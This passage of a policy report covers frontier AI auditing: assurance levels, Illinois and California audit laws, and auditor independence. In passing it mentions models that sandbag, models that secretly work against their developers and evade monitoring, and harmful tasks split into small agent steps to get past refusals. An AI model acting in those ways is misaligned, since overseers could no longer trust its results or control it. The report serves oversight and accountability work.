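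The government also has to decide whether to limit how incident reports can be used against the companies that submit them. A parliamentary committee recommended expanding such protections for voluntary disclosures, and the review recommended exploring similar ones. These protections could encourage the kind of reports that the Commission has struggled to get in Europe, since a company has little reason to volunteer evidence that could be used to prosecute it. If the protections were too broad, a developer could escape punishment for reckless testing by reporting it promptly. Protecting reports of near misses while keeping penalties for actual harm would be a reasonable compromise.

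### Who must test, and who sees the result

| Rule and status | Who must test | Method | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: law, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of models with systemic risk; under the Code, outside evaluators too, with two exceptions | "State of the art", with details in the Code | The AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher; possible recall |
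| CAISI's agreements: voluntary | Nobody; the centre tests models that developers provide | Unpublished | The centre, other agencies and the developer | None announced |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework: voluntary for developers | Nobody; the government tests models that developers submit | Classified cyber benchmarks | Government agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | None |
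| White House accord: signed, not legally binding | Six companies and their outside auditors | Undefined | Each company's board committee; no duty to publish | None |
| California's SB 53: law since January 2026 | Large frontier developers, as described in their own frameworks | The developer's choice | The public gets a summary; a state office gets summaries on internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
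| New York's RAISE Act: law, effective January 2027 | Large frontier developers, as described in their own frameworks | The developer's choice | The public gets a summary; a state office oversees developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Australia's plan: announced, no bill yet | Independent evaluators, with access from frontier companies | Undefined | Undefined | "Significant", but undefined |

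## Who checks that a standard has been met?

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor, and an Illinois law will require annual audits from 2028. There is not yet any agreement on what the auditors should check or who is qualified to do it.

Testing a model, auditing a company and certifying a product are different jobs. A tester measures something about a model, such as how often it completes a simulated cyberattack. An auditor examines a company's records, systems and staff to find out whether its claims are true and whether it follows the rules that apply to it. An audit could find problems that don't show up in tests of the model, such as a developer keeping the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a badly protected server. A certifier gives written assurance that a product meets a set of requirements,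 so nobody could certify a model as safe without an agreed meaning of "safe".

### How other industries check the checkers

Laboratories that test children's bicycle helmets are accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, which requires them to show that their methods work, estimate the uncertainty of their results and be impartial. Accreditation covers only named kinds of test, so a laboratory accredited for helmet drop tests can't claim accreditation for chemical tests. Laboratories also test the same item and compare results. The International Network's joint exercises do something similar for AI, but they are research, and no laboratory loses its status for getting a different result.

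Under ISO/IEC 17065, an organisation that certifies a product may not design it or advise its maker on it, and the person who decides on the certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. For AI, a firm that helped a developer build its filters could not then certify them.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds to the general rules for organisations that certify management systems. It requires auditors who assess a company against ISO/IEC 42001 to know about AI, and covers how much time they should spend on the audit. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the resulting certificate covers the safety of any particular model.

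### What a frontier AI audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something broader than any of these. In its definition, an outside party verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that already assess frontier models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations could gain work if the idea spreads.

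The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It would also cover the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the public product, while employees use an internal model with wider permissions.
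- The developer loosens a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the finding no longer describes what customers use.
- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat carries them out as part of an agent that splits the work into many small steps.
- The public service is well protected, but the servers that store the weights are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

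### Four levels of assurance

An audit can take three weeks or go on for years. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know which kind they are looking at. Each level includes the access listed for the levels above it in the table.

| Level | Time | Main access | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
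| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; safety cases; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
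| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; visits at short notice by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells it. The audit can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, as well as obvious gaps between a policy and the documents behind it. It would miss abilities that need skilled elicitation, models the company didn't mention, and any deliberate concealment. It also provides little evidence about the company beyond the one system.

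AAL-2 relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. The auditor checks that the model being audited is the one customers use, looks for signs that it underperforms on purpose, and compares written policies with what staff say happens. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results. But the auditor sees only samples and assumes they are representative.

As in safety testing, an audit of a small sample can miss many violations. If a company broke its own rules in 5% of its safety decisions, an auditor who checked 20 of them at random would have a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the company chose which decisions the auditor checked, the chance could be much higher.

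AAL-3 would catch most concealment, because the auditor could follow training runs and releases as they happen. It could still fail if someone tampered with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, is meant to hold up against a well-funded company or state that is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think it may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

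Only AAL-1 was achievable when the proposal came out in January 2026. One example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They were much less confident about AAL-3 and AAL-4, which they thought might be possible in 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

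The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, not the company's safety. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. The label would still help an insurer distinguish a three-week review of one model from a year-long audit inside the company.

### People, secrets, money and time

An auditor needs to understand AI evaluation, security and corporate governance, and sometimes a subject such as virology. Few people know even two of these fields well. Many who understand frontier models also own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor without such shares take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for parts of it. A recent employee of a developer could then work on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit.

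Access also creates a security risk, because an auditor's laptop could become the easiest place to steal a developer's secrets. Companies considering a merger already deal with this by letting a small team read confidential files in a controlled room. Software can help too. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system that hides the developer's model from the tester and the tester's questions from the developer, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

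The cost estimates are very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a frontier developer. Staff time and release delays may matter more.

The hardest problem may be keeping findings current, because changes to a model or its filters can make a finding out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases when they happen, and use software to watch for changes in the product. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and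 filter settings, and would expire when one of them changed. This would work only with an agreed rule on how large a change must be to end a certificate.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The requirement applies to large frontier developers, defined by the same computing and revenue thresholds as in California's SB 53. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first crosses those thresholds, whichever is later.

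According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

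The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on its own premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could make the auditor's work harder to check later.

The auditor mainly determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. As in California, compliance largely means following a safety framework the developer wrote itself. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls. The audit report must explain every material deviation, recommend improvements, describe the method and any conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

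According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from finance, where auditing standards cover how auditors gather evidence and separate accounting standards define a correct set of accounts. Frontier AI has no accepted equivalent of either. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing a frontier system.

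Without such criteria, a developer can fare better in an honest audit by making vaguer promises. Suppose one developer promises to have experts spend 200 hours attacking its safeguards, and they spend 180. Another promises "appropriate testing" and does 20 hours. The auditor would have to consider whether the first developer had deviated from its framework, and might find nothing wrong at the second, even though the first did nine times as much testing. If the law or an agreed standard required at least 150 hours, the first would pass and the second would fail.

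Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Latham & Watkins. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

The maximum fines are the same as in New York. Skipping an AAL-2 audit would save a company roughly as much as the $1 million it could be fined for a first violation, though anyone could notice that the report was missing from its website.

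### California regulates the auditors

California does not require frontier developers to have an audit, but two laws approved in September 2026 regulate the people who offer audits.

SB 813 lets a state body, the Government Operations Agency, designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). An applicant must show that it has technical experts, can assess an AI system's risks, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it examines. The bill (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) allows an IVO to accept payment from that company at market rates, but not payment that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over false statements or lapses in cybersecurity.

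The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO. The Illinois duty begins the same day, so the first Illinois auditors may have to be hired before California has designated any IVOs.

Under SB 813, applicants to become IVOs propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency has to consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, but the bill does not require every IVO to use the same test. Two IVOs could therefore examine the same model with different methods and reach different conclusions while both following the law. IVOs must submit yearly summaries of their methods, so outsiders can see some of the differences.

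Earlier versions of the bill went further. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes one in which a state commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety. Under a still earlier version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

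Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. This seems wise while the standards are so immature. A legal presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek audits, but also a reason to seek the most lenient auditor. Without it, they have less incentive to take part in the framework, which the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes as voluntary.

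The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures a model's hacking ability may therefore fall outside the rule.

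Registered auditors must give the company a signed report and avoid any interest or relationship likely to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules under certain conditions because their own board regulates them.

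One safeguard became weaker during drafting. According to the official digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company afterward has a reason to be lenient.

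### OpenAI's outside assessors

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November 2026, without waiting for these laws. California's attorney general had just sued the company, calling the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI said the assessments under these agreements would also support its commitments under the White House accord.

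- **Apollo Research** will examine whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It gets training data, records of flagged behaviour and records of how OpenAI intervened.
- **METR** will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
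- **Transluce**, a research organisation, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after the main training.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training to help find faults.

Depending on the assessment, the outside assessors can see intermediate versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the staff responsible. Most evaluators get much less, with access only to a finished model. Some of the assessors' access resembles what AAL-2 or AAL-3 would require.

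These assessments are still not an audit of the company. They concentrate on whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. The announced tasks do not cover the security of the weights, whether models could help someone make biological weapons, or how managers decide whether to release a model. No lead auditor combines the findings into one conclusion. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so later work could fill some of the gaps.

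Control over publication is less clear than access. OpenAI has said that reports will follow, and Goodfire will publish its discoveries, although its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro does not report whether OpenAI can edit, delay or block these publications. This matters because METR needed OpenAI's approval for its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers would trust the reports more if the contracts prevented OpenAI from changing them, even if it never tried to.

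Other arrangements have been narrower. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report covered one document, and outside experts have reviewed OpenAI's safety work on an open-weight model. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested each other's systems. A competitor has the necessary skill and a strong incentive to find faults, but each company might be lenient in the hope of the same treatment.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

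The Illinois and California laws both forbid paying an auditor based on the result of the audit. This prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but an auditor still wants to be hired again. If a contract is worth $1 million a year and might last ten years, a harsh report in the first year could cost the auditor $9 million in later work. The auditor could also lose access to the models, which may matter more to a nonprofit than the money.

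Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples of how financial audits can fail when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. The United States responded to Enron and other scandals by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies, but conflicts of interest have persisted.

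Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10 or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that this limit would be hard to meet. A firm that audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get 16.7% of its revenue from each. It could stay below the limit by also auditing ordinary software companies, but a small specialist such as Apollo Research might find that hard. Brundage and colleagues suggest the limit for AI may have to be higher.

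Share ownership is just as awkward to regulate. A rule against holding shares in a developer is simple to apply to direct holdings, but many people own a little of Google through an index fund, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from direct holdings and require disclosure of other holdings.

They also want researchers to develop ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the company being audited, and hope for progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require the money to come from a source other than that company. Illinois's emergency management agency will charge large developers a share of the cost of running the law. It could collect audit fees the same way, then assign the auditor. Developers would still pay, but they could not pick a lenient firm or dismiss a strict one. The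 state would need enough expertise to choose auditors well.

Auditors also need to be checked. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards, that would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California's agency will have a similar power over IVOs, but SB 813 does not require it to repeat any of their work. An inspector who only reads the report would notice a missing signature more easily than a bad test.

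Common contract terms could protect an auditor's freedom to report. Developers and evaluators now negotiate most contracts privately, so outsiders rarely know who set the scope or who could block publication. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, has written a standard, AEF-1, that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Companies should be able to correct factual errors and have their objections published, but not change the auditor's conclusion. If a company refuses to provide information without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as a financial auditor would.

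Reports should also state plainly what the auditor did not check. Much of the public believes that a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, which is more than auditors promise. A developer that announces it has "passed" an Illinois audit could similarly lead people to believe its models are guaranteed to be safe, when the auditor may have found only that the developer followed its own framework.

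Independent researchers also need protection, since they may find faults that a hired auditor misses. Someone who tries to break a model's safeguards could violate the developer's terms of use and face a lawsuit or lose access. Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor", a promise that neither the government nor the developer will punish testing done in good faith. It would apply only to people who follow established good practice, and would not excuse an auditor whose carelessness caused harm. The existing laws protect insiders more than outsiders. AB 1405 forbids auditors from punishing employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, and SB 315 gives similar protection to developers' safety staff.
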